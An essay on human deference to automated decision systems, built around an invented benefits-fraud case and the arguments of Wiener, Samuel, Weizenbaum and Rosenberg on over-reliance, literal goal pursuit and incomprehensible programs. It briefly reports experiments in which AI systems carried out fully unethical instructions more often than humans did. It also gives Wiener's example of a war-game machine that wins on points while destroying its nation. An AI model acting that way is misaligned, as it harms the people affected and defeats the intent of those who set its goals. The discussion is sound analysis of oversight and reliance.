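# Deference to automated decision systems and the critique of uncritical trust in machines

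## What it means to defer to a machine

People defer to a machine when they adopt its output as their own judgement or decision because the machine produced it. Arguments over whether they should are about as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, from the late 1940s, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, a generation later, warned that people were handing decisions to machines they did not understand, partly to escape blame for those decisions. Psychologists who compared experts with statistical formulas had nearly the opposite worry, that people ignore machines whose judgements are better than their own. Engineers who study pilots and plant operators see both failures and want people to rely on a machine to the degree that it is reliable. The dispute concerns automated decision systems, which are computer systems that either decide a case or recommend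 a decision to the person who does.

In an invented case, a benefits officer opens a claim for help with rent. Software has compared the claim with bank records and found that the claimant receives £600 a month that the claim form does not mention. The screen shows a red label, "probable fraud", above a button that stops the payment. The officer has forty claims to clear by the evening. She presses the button and opens the next claim. The £600 came from the claimant's sister, who was repaying a loan, and the bank statement in the file has the word "loan" beside every transfer.

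The officer deferred, because the label was her whole reason for acting. If she had read the statement, found no explanation in it and decided to stop the payment, she would have agreed with the machine without deferring to it. The office's records would look the same in both cases, which makes deference hard to study from the outside.

### Informing, recommending, deciding

An agency could install this software in three ways. It can inform the officer by showing the £600 without interpreting it. It can recommend, by adding the label and the button. In both cases it is a decision aid, a system that only recommends or alerts and leaves the decision to a person. In the third arrangement, the software decides unless someone objects. It stops the payment overnight, and the payment restarts only if the officer cancels the stop or the claimant complains.

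All three can include human oversight, meaning that a person can review, override or stop the system, but that person's task differs in each. An officer who receives only information must form her own view, while one who receives a recommendation needs a reason to disagree with it. When the machine decides by default, someone must first notice that there is something to disagree with. If only the claimant can object, checking falls to the person who sees the least of the file.

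British welfare offers an example of each. Under powers that the Department for Work and Pensions announced in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, banks flag accounts that may show a breach of benefit rules, such as undeclared savings. The department says a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and only prompts further enquiry, so the flag serves as information. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, from IBTimes UK, reports that the department is also testing a machine-learning model, a program that derives its scoring rule from past cases, to help pick Universal Credit claims for review. Staff still decide what happens to the payment.

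The model is a decision aid for decisions about money, but it may come close to deciding who must undergo a review, if officials simply work down its list. In October 2026 a minister told the UK Parliament, in the written answer *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the trial, since a review is not a fraud investigation. But a review is a burden in itself, and only 21% of reviews find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group quoted by IBTimes UK. That figure describes the review programme, not the new model.

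British child benefit offers the nearest case of a machine that decides unless someone objects. *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki*, an article in the Polish-language outlet Polish Express, gives second-hand figures from the Guardian on an anti-fraud drive by HMRC, the British tax authority. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 parents, who then had to prove their case. Of these, 17,048 turned out to be entitled and about 1,100 did not; the rest of the cases were still open. One parent lost the benefit after missing a flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in.

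### Trust, reliance and dependence

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. Trust can lead a person to intend to rely on a machine, but circumstances can still prevent them from doing so. For example, an operator may trust a device but leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort.

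People may also rely on a system they don't trust. The benefits officer may think the software crude and press the button anyway, because she has thirty-nine claims left. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risks among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reviews research that includes cases of people accepting advice from AI systems they had reservations about. So a survey in which officers express little trust in the software is poor evidence that they ignore it. An officer may also follow a flag she doubts to protect herself, if her manager will question every flag she overrides and none that she follows.

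The officer in this case accepted a flag today but could refuse one tomorrow. An agency is in a different position if it no longer has staff who could assess the claim without the software. It is then institutionally dependent on the software, which can happen even if every officer is careful. Deskilling can lead to this dependence. It means that people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the task. For example, experienced assessors may retire and leave successors who have only ever worked from flags.

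An organisation can also come to depend on a machine because of the volume of its work. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, has roughly 500 people in its fraud unit to cover 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per person per day. About 250 models run daily to find the claims worth examining. The staff may be fully able to judge a claim, and may examine each flagged one carefully, but without the models they would not know which ones to open. The agency's way of working therefore depends on the models, though it would be a stretch to call this a lost ability, since 500 people could never have read 5 million claims a day.

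Depending on a machine's judgement also differs from simply depending on computers. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that when a cyber attack disrupted some of the British benefits department's online services in November 2026, some claimants could not update their circumstances, though regular payments continued. The attack interrupted a service, but it did not reveal whether officials could still assess a claim unaided.

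### Ways of relying badly

A flag is right or wrong, and the officer follows it or overrides it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, the researchers sorted every trial into the four combinations. Applied to the benefits office they look like this:

| | The flag is right | The flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer follows it** | She stops a payment to someone who hid a wage | Over-reliance: she stops a payment over a repaid loan |
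| **Officer overrides it** | Under-reliance: she keeps paying someone who hid a wage, because he sounded honest on the telephone | She reads "loan" on the statement and keeps paying |

Overriding an automated system is not necessarily safer than deferring to it. In that experiment, the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

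Both failures have long occurred outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. One form of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when one would accept equally good advice from a human. The officer shows it if she dismisses the software's warning but would have acted on the same warning from an equally accurate colleague.

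Two terms describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information, as when the officer reads the label instead of the bank statement. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked. The officer would be complacent if she opened every statement in her first month, found that nearly every flag was justified, and had stopped opening them by the sixth. The two overlap a good deal in practice, but an officer can show automation bias on her first morning, before the machine has a track record that could make her complacent.

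In *Automation*, a report for NASA on simulated flight tasks, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as the officer did with the loan. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. Suppose the next claim on her list has no label, but a payslip in the file shows a job the claimant never declared. She approves the claim because nothing on the screen is red. Commission errors in a benefits office tend to surface because people who lose their rent money complain, but people who are overpaid rarely do. An agency that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore miss most omission errors of this kind.

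An aid can cause such errors and still be worth having. Skitka's participants did better overall with an automated monitor than without one, but they missed more of the events that it did not flag.

### Why results do not settle the matter

Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, as far as the person could have told the difference. Without a condition like this last one, we would have to judge the officer by her luck. Definitions in current research also depend on the ability to tell the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, adopts a definition that requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on that distinction.

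Suppose the £600 had been wages after all. The officer would then have stopped a payment that the rules did not allow, but for the same reason as before and still without reading the statement, so the good outcome would not make her decision any more justified. Nor does a bad outcome by itself make reliance unjustified. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment then goes badly. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which a model predicts that the borrower is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is judged by outcome, it was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though nobody could have told the two apart beforehand.

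They propose judging the strategy instead. Relying on the machine is appropriate when the person could expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the machine is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow it when unsure, and a rare error does not make that choice wrong.

Much then depends on what "expect" means. The officer might base her expectation on the software's general record alone, or she might add what she knows about this sort of claim. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snowy landscapes, where experienced photographers override it. If the officer knows that her software treats every regular transfer as income, its average accuracy is a bad guide to a claim that depends on a regular transfer. She could also have easily checked the transfer, since the statement was already in the file.

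The comparison also leaves out how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 83 of every 100 flags like this one are right, and that stopping an honest claimant's rent money does five times the harm of paying a dishonest one. Stopping the payment then has an expected harm of 0.17 × 5 = 0.85, and continuing it 0.83 × 1 = 0.83. Stopping it is therefore slightly worse, even though the flag is very probably right. Under these assumptions, stopping payments does less expected harm only when more than five in six flags are right. In most offices, looking further before acting is better than either option.

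*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. In those cases, the rule "follow whichever of you is more often right" gives no guidance.

### Where people meet such systems in 2026

The red label could come from a points formula that a clerk could work out by hand, and many systems in use are little more than that. Others use machine learning. The British benefits department has a model that identifies child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* cites the department's own estimate that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the time of 49 full-time staff. American states face financial penalties if their food-stamp programmes make too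 many payment errors, and they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

A score of 0.83 from a scoring formula at least indicates some doubt. Language models produce text in reply to a request, and those of 2025 could not reliably estimate their own uncertainty. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* counts this among the things that foster over-reliance, along with organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative.

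Agents are language models that take a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve each action or let all of them through. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let everything through in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises with experience. These users are choosing to move from a machine that recommends to one that decides unless someone objects. They are not necessarily being careless. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder considers the increase small.

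### Four positions and what divides them

Wiener held that a machine follows the instructions people gave it, which may not be the ones they meant, and that people who let it decide remain responsible for the results. Weizenbaum held that some decisions should be left to people however well a computer performs, and that institutions that organize themselves around programs nobody understands give up the power to choose otherwise. Defenders of mechanical prediction, which uses a fixed rule or statistical formula instead of an expert's judgement of the case, answer that the formula usually does at least as well as the expert. They conclude that an officer who prefers her own judgement makes extra mistakes that harm claimants and taxpayers. Lee and See, like most automation researchers, want people's reliance on a machine to match what it can do in the case at hand.

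Views on deference to machines differ on five questions. The first is whether people trust machines too much, or reject good advice about as often as they accept bad advice. The second is whether a human check catches the machine's errors. If it seldom does, people cannot follow the advice to match their reliance to the machine's reliability. The third, on which Weizenbaum's case rests heavily, is whether users and institutions lose the ability to do without the machine. The fourth is whether public bodies that kept defending wrong computer output after people had shown them the errors believed the computer or merely found it convenient to believe it. The fifth is whether a person must answer for a decision. Greater accuracy alone cannot settle this, because somebody may owe an explanation to a claimant who has lost her rent money even when the software was right.

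## Wiener's case against handing decisions to machines

Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on a new anti-aircraft cannon, which led him and several colleagues to develop cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. As Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener soon began to write and lecture about what such machines would do to society. Over sixteen years of books, articles and interviews, he raised several objections to letting them make decisions. He seldom separated these objections, but they call for different remedies. A machine may act before anyone can correct it. It may reach the goal its makers gave it while sacrificing something they forgot to mention. People may also use it to escape blame or avoid the effort of thinking.

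### Correction that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) grants that people can probably come to understand any machine they build eventually. But because a machine can be faster than people even when it is no cleverer, understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to do its work. They can then still criticize the machine in theory, but too late to be useful, like a driver who brakes after the car has hit the wall.

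To the objection that somebody can always switch the machine off, Wiener replied that the operator must also know in time that she should. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but his body does not tell him what position he is in, so he cannot stand up and is as helpless as someone who is paralysed.

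Suppose a fault makes the benefits software count loans as income, and it stops 200 payments a night. The first complaints reach a manager after three nights. By then the software has stopped 600 payments, even though its off switch worked the whole time.

"Speed" is a slightly misleading name for this problem, which depends on whether the damage, especially irreversible damage, happens before anyone learns of it. One of Wiener's examples unfolds slowly. A bottle factory runs at maximum output until unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener remarked that the trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

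Put this way, the argument is narrower than a general warning against computers. An agency can address it by slowing the machine down, making its actions easy to reverse, or learning their effects sooner. A letter giving claimants two weeks to reply before a payment stopped would resolve much of the concern.

Delay can also cause harm, which Wiener did not weigh. His own wartime work is an example, since a gun crew that waits for someone to check the aim will miss the aircraft. Where no person could act in time, the alternative to a machine that nobody can correct may be to do nothing. Still, Weizenbaum later built on this passage, and people who review the output of today's systems face the same difficulty.

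### Getting exactly what one asked for

Wiener's favourite illustration was W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener took the moral to be that magic grants what people ask for, even if that is not what they should have asked for or what they intended, and he expected machines to be just as literal.

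The example Wiener cared about most was a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. He explained in 1960 that such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to train it on a war game, with rules for what counts as winning. If those rules left out the survival of the country, the machine might work exactly as designed and still find a policy that won on points and destroyed the nation.

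The same thing can happen in a benefits office. If the agency tells its software only to minimise overpayments, the perfect solution is to stop every payment. No agency would accept that, but it might not notice if the software learned to stop payments to people who are entitled to them but rarely complain.

Wiener changed his mind about which machines follow instructions literally. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he compared machines that cannot learn to the monkey's paw. He compared machines that can learn to the bottled spirit of the *Arabian Nights*, which is under no obligation to decide as its owner would. By 1964 he thought that learning machines would be literal as well. The two ideas are compatible because a learning machine is tied to the goal it was given but finds its own means, so its designers cannot approve the means in advance.

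Wiener described a partial remedy. A designer can build the rules of chess into a learning machine either as a constraint, which it cannot break, or as a preference, which it can learn to override. If the rules are a constraint, the machine may develop new tactics but will keep playing chess. National survival would also have to be a constraint. But this remedy works only if someone thinks of the constraint beforehand, and the father in the story did not think to mention his son when he made his wish.

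People who pursue a goal themselves can usually leave it vague, because they look at partial results and change course. They need to foresee only a little at a time. The designers of a machine that runs to the end without inspection must foresee everything at the start. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over.

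In checkers, winning is both the goal and the measure, but in other tasks even a careful designer may find the real goal hard to measure. Wiener thought a good translation should give its readers the same impression as the original gave to its own readers. Since no machine could test for that, he suggested having one machine translate from English into Danish and another translate the result back, then comparing the two English texts. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines could pass it by replacing every English word with a fixed nonsense word and then reversing the replacement, but a Danish reader would be left with gibberish.

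### Moving the blame

People may have a bad reason for using a machine even when it is slow, well specified and easy to stop. Wiener used the term "gadget worshiper" for engineers and managers who admire machines for lacking human weaknesses. They like machines even more than meek subordinates because machines never talk back. He suspected that they also wanted to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, on superiors, or on a device that they could not fully understand but that had a "presumed objectivity". He admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any concrete case.

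Most of Wiener's examples involve no machine. Castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat. The men in a firing squad know that some of their cartridges are blank, so each can hope he killed nobody. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, pleaded that he had obeyed orders.

The castaways don't really belong in this list. If nobody has a better claim to live than anyone else, drawing lots may be the fairest thing they can do, and no one pretends that the result shows who deserves to die. The label "probable fraud", by contrast, is a judgement. Someone chose what would count as suspicious, and an officer who uses the label to avoid responsibility treats that choice as a neutral fact.

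Wiener also held that the attempt to pass on responsibility fails. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he warned that anyone who throws responsibility onto a machine, "whether it can learn or not", will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". He objected to handing over a choice "without continuing to accept a full responsibility" for it, and to letting a machine decide before people have examined the laws of its action and found them acceptable. An agency that had examined its software and found it acceptable, and that answered for every stopped payment as its own act, would meet both conditions. Bynum takes this part of the book to mean that people should never trust machines to make critical decisions in their place, which is stricter than Wiener's wording. That reading fits learning machines better, since the laws of their action may change after an agency has examined them.

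Recent experiments lend some support to the suspicion about motives. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes research by Köbis and colleagues in which people who could profit from a lie were more dishonest when they delegated the decision to an AI system than when they made it themselves. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), the same group found that people requested more dishonesty when they could set a general goal or supply examples than when they had to dictate each action. A vague instruction lets someone profit from a lie without ordering one. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human agents did, which supports Wiener's remark about subordinates who never talk back. Still, a benefits officer gains no money by stopping the wrong payment, so these results are better evidence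 about people who cheat than about officials who are afraid of a hard decision.

People may also find it harder than they hope to shift blame onto a machine. In an experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants judged cases in which a team had caused a bad outcome. They held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person.

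The 2023 book chapter *God, Golem, and Gadget Worshippers* describes gadget worshippers a little differently, as people who surrender control in ways that do not suit what the machines can do. On that reading, gadget worship becomes less of a fault as machines improve. Better machines do not excuse the wish to escape blame, however, and a machine with an excellent record is more useful to someone who has that wish.

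### Saving the effort

In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He warned that people will be in trouble if they let machines decide even how to use the machines, "whether you call it laziness or cowardice".

It matters whether we call this deference cowardice or laziness, because a coward knows there is a hard decision to make and wants someone else to make it, while a lazy person never notices the decision. If the benefits agency put the bank statement on the same screen as the label, a lazy officer might read it, but an officer who wants to avoid responsibility for the decision would have a reason not to.

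When asked whether people were using computers intelligently, Wiener said that they were in 10 per cent of cases. The figure is only an opinion, since he offered no count and, when the interviewer turned to unintelligent automation, said that examples were not his field. His stronger point was that it takes intelligence to know what to give a machine, yet many buyers use one to "buy intelligence that isn't there". The thinking therefore falls to whoever sets the machine's goal, and it goes undone if that person neglects it.

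In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had called this missing skill "know-what", as opposed to know-how. He told of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano and was fascinated by its mechanism but had no particular interest in music.

Wiener did not object to saving effort with machines, and he was happy to leave bookkeeping and ticket sales to computers. But he did not accept that people must use whatever they can build. In the U.S. News & World Report interview, he granted that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to make these machines, but he insisted that using them remained a decision. He pointed out that a country that has made a new weapon need not use it immediately.

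### The governing machine

The person who hands a decision to a machine may not stand to suffer from it. In December 1948 the Dominican friar Père Dubarle reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner* (a machine for governing). It would collect information on production, markets and opinion, predict how people would behave, and work out the most favourable decision. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every contest and could leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation.

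Dubarle doubted that a governing machine would work soon, because people change the rules of the game as they play. He cited the failure of the Gallup Poll in the 1948 American election as an example. He thought the machine's predictions could become stable if most people were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or if they were willing to leave their decisions to a few people.

Wiener quoted the review at length and agreed with much of it, but he thought the machine was far too crude to seize power. He feared instead that some people would use such machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) dates this passage to 1950. Wiener added that political leaders might not need the machine if their methods of control were as narrow as a machine's.

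Wiener also argued that an organisation that uses its members as "cogs and levers and rods" is a machine made of flesh and blood, and that people who leave their decisions to a bureau or a corporation run the same risks as people who leave them to a computer. A benefits office that stopped payments by a rigid paper rule, with clerks who were not allowed to read the bank statement, would be no better than the software. This broadens Wiener's case but weakens it as an argument against computers in particular. With a computer, the same fault occurs faster and at lower cost, and the decisions may seem more objective than those of a clerk with a rule book.

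### Why a fail-safe is not enough

Engineers of Wiener's day put much faith in fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump that breaks down should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener considered such devices legitimate and often necessary. But engineers must know which failure to guard against before they fit one, and the worst dangers "do not bear a label on their face".

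A second limitation, which follows from Wiener's examples, is that a fail-safe takes effect only when something breaks. Neither the bottle factory nor the machine that won the war on points broke down. Benefits software that keeps paying everyone whenever it crashes has a good fail-safe, but the fail-safe does nothing on a normal night, when the software runs as designed and counts loans as income. One could instead build a machine that stops whenever it meets something unfamiliar, but it would have to recognise the unfamiliar in time, which is the problem of the ataxic patient again.

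Wiener instead asked for better information before the decision. He told U.S. News & World Report that people were calling for systems to indicate when to push the nuclear button. He wanted systems that would show what would happen if someone pushed it under many different circumstances and, above all, when not to push it.

### Samuel's reply

In September 1960, *Science* published a refutation of Wiener's argument by Arthur Samuel, an expert at IBM and a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Samuel is best known for a program that played checkers, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. Wiener had used that program as evidence. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat Samuel, and Wiener concluded that Samuel no longer had completely effective control of it.

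Samuel rejected this argument. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set. Samuel was responding to Wiener, and the version quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

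Samuel knew that his program could surprise its programmer, so it would be unfair to read him as denying this. His claim is stronger if read as being about where the program's behavior comes from. Each move results from applying instructions that a person wrote to games that were actually played, and at no point does the machine acquire a goal of its own. Talk of machines taking over therefore distracts from the people who build and use them.

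How much this proves depends on what "put in" means. Wiener described how such a program learns. It scores each possible move by adding up several factors, such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the weights are 9, 4 and 4. A move that gains one unit of command scores 9, and a move that gains one unit of mobility and two of pieces scores 4 + 8 = 12, so the program chooses the second. It then reviews past games, finds the weights that would have best matched the wins, and changes its own to 10, 3 and 2. Now the first move scores 10 and the second 3 + 4 = 7, so the program chooses the first. Samuel put in the factors and the rule for adjusting the weights, but he didn't choose or foresee the new preference. Wiener's evidence was that Samuel lost to his own program and had to learn more about checkers before he could beat it again.

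Both men were partly right, and Wiener's four arguments depend only on the part he got right. An entirely obedient machine can still act faster than people can correct it, as the sorcerer's apprentice finds when the enchanted broom goes on fetching water. Literalness follows from Samuel's own principle, because if nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, the machine will have no concern for the son whom nobody mentioned. If the machine's intentions are really the programmer's, nobody can pass the blame to the machine, which was Wiener's point about responsibility. The argument about laziness concerns a fault in the user, so it holds whatever the machine is like.

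Samuel's objection does apply to Wiener's talk of domination. In the same article, Wiener compared the machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up controlling his Roman master, and he wrote that the rule of machines was coming nearer. These remarks suggest a machine with aims of its own, which none of the four arguments requires. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a modern version of Samuel's objection, arguing that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in humans and does not come with intelligence.

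Machine learning has since weakened Samuel's principle without making it false. He wrote that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it "as to how to proceed", and in his own program a person at least chose the factors. Developers of many current systems supply examples and a measure of success, and the training process finds both the factors and the weights. People still supply the data and the training rule, but they may be unable to say what the training produced. Samuel's view was also not the only one among researchers at the time. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, describes how Oliver Selfridge suggested in the 1950s that programs could learn new patterns from experience, and held that experience affects what we regard as significant.

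### What depended on the computers of the time

Some of Wiener's claims are out of date. He told U.S. News & World Report that computers could not compare with people in handling data that "haven't yet jelled", and that it was not economical to try to make them do so. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he gave a physical reason, which was that a computer with as many parts as the brain would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper. He also thought any computer would have to reject the material of poems and novels as formless, but language models now write both on request.

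In drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) noted that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he believed that their bulk would always limit them. Storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought beyond them, had since become their main use. Samuel conceded that the new machines would probably have made Wiener more worried, but he still considered the later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also thought that computers had done far more good than harm. That record is fair evidence against Wiener's more pessimistic views, but twenty good years in offices and factories provide little evidence about a machine in charge of nuclear weapons.

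Wiener's advice on translation and medicine is also partly out of date. He wanted an expert translator to correct and teach the machine, but he allowed that it might one day learn enough to work almost alone. For diagnosis, he thought the machine should pick out evidence and leave the conclusion to the doctor, because a "closed, permanent policy" would sooner or later cause many deaths. Better machines need less correction, but the objection to a permanent policy applies however good the machine is. Diseases and treatments change, and the machine will go on applying a rule that was excellent when its makers set it.

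The argument from speed gets stronger as machines improve, because a more capable machine gets more done before anyone understands it. It is less clear whether the argument from literalness does too. A machine with a good model of people might infer that the father wants his son alive, which Wiener's machines could not do. But it must also give weight to that inference, and whether it does depends on how people built it. Sometimes there is also no preference to infer. If a benefits agency has never decided how many honest claimants it will cut off to catch one cheat, any tradeoff the machine applies will be one that nobody chose.

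Of Wiener's arguments, the one about laziness weakens most as machines improve. If a machine thinks better than an officer does, it may be sensible to leave the thinking to it, and Wiener never compared machines' mistakes with those of the people they would replace. He wanted people and computers each to do the tasks that belong to them, and he called for a study of systems that combine the two, without prejudice in either direction. But he offered no test for telling when a task has passed from one to the other.

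## Weizenbaum's case against dependence on computers

Joseph Weizenbaum helped build the kind of system he later warned about. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, he fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936, worked on early banking software for General Electric and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. He feared that people would have plenty of time to stop a machine but would no longer know how to work without it, whereas Wiener had feared that they would be too slow to stop it.

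In a 1972 essay and in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that nobody understood many of the programs that governments relied on, and that institutions which had adopted computers by choice could no longer give them up. He also argued that people should keep certain tasks for themselves however capable computers became. Each of these arguments can be accepted without the others, and his critics barely addressed the one about institutions' dependence on computers.

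### Programs with a theory and programs without one

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum praised two programs, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for applied mathematics. He thought each could handle more of its subject than many specialists could. Both were based on theories that people had written down. If a user thinks Mathlab has given her a wrong answer, and there is no bug, she disagrees with a piece of mathematics that she can look up and dispute.

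He contrasted these with many of the programs that managers used, above all in the government and the military, such as the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. He called such programs "enormous patchworks" of techniques that teams had strung together over many years until they worked. There was no theory to consult, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anyone used the result, so nobody could explain the whole. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that understanding might come too late, and said this had now happened.

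Suppose the benefits software applies a single written rule that counts every regular transfer as income unless the claimant shows that it is a loan. The woman whose sister is repaying her knows what to send in. Now suppose instead that programmers have spent fifteen years adding exceptions, one to reduce false alarms about students and another to undo a side effect of the first, and that several of them combined to stop her payment. Neither the officer nor anyone else can tell her what she would have to prove to restart it.

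Weizenbaum concluded that decisions come to follow criteria that nobody knows explicitly, and that nobody can safely change those criteria, because a substantial change to a program that no one understands will probably break it. He gave the mild example of the operating systems of certain large computers, which no one liked but no one could abandon because too many people depended on them.

Weizenbaum also thought that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". His father used to invoke the highest authority by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could then read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's computer systems had no authors in this sense, so nobody had a basis for challenging them.

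To say that responsibility "evaporated" is too strong. The people who bought the targeting system and ordered the bombing are as responsible as if they had followed a bad map. But when the system is a patchwork, no one can explain the decision. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, wrote *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) after a seminar with Weizenbaum, to restate the book's good points more calmly. He insisted that a human is responsible for anything a machine does until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. Kuipers was saying who ought to answer for a machine's actions, while Weizenbaum was describing officials who no longer felt they had to, so both may well be right.

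The essay also gives little evidence about the systems that worried Weizenbaum most. In the one accident it describes, on 11 September 1971, a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons at once. The accident shows how far a computer can multiply a mistake, but it is a poor example of a system beyond anyone's understanding, because somebody evidently traced the mistake to the program.

### How a patchwork forces people to rely on it

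Ronni Rosenberg, whom Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, worked out the steps from patchwork to dependence in her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). She pointed out that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline reservation system may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but very complex to the analysts who have to modify it.

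A user does not have to know how a program works inside. Rosenberg's example was MACSYMA, a very large program that solved problems in integral calculus. Most of its users could ignore its code because they knew calculus and could recognise a mistake. Problems arise when users have no such theory to check a program against.

Commercial programs easily lose whatever order they had. When a fault appears, customers want the system running again quickly, so a programmer adds a fix. He may have learned while looking for the fault that the whole program needs reorganising, but that costs too much once people are using it, and it is duller work than finding the fault. After enough fixes, it is often impossible to predict what the program will do. Meanwhile the team keeps changing, so the people who maintain the program are not the ones who designed it.

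Users who discover a fault that nobody can repair must abandon the system or adapt to its quirks. Rosenberg observed that they often depend on it too much to consider going back to the old way of working. Checking its output is also impractical, because they would have to do the work that they bought the computer to do. She quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, on the absurdity of paying someone to spend a week on what a computer does in five minutes. So users accept the output. Rosenberg wrote that when people cannot understand a system, their belief that it is correct "reduces to faith".

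Rosenberg called the end point "unjustified trust", but in Lee and See's terms it is forced reliance, since an officer can act on the output without believing it. Training officers to be more sceptical might therefore leave their behaviour unchanged.

The argument also leaves out an option. Besides redoing all the work or accepting all the output, users could test the system. Rosenberg accepted that hard testing can partly establish confidence in a program, though she was unsure that people could always carry it out. She had reason to doubt this for a patchwork. Twenty exceptions, each of which either applies to a claim or does not, can combine in 2^20 ways, or more than a million. A tester who tried one combination a minute, day and night, would need about two years.

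But an agency can check a program without understanding it or trying every combination. It can take 1,000 stopped payments at random and ask experienced officers to examine each file, which shows roughly how often the software is wrong but not why. The result may no longer hold after the next fix, and it does not help a claimant who wants to know what to dispute. The check also requires officers who can still assess a claim unaided, and an agency that has relied on the software for long enough may not have any.

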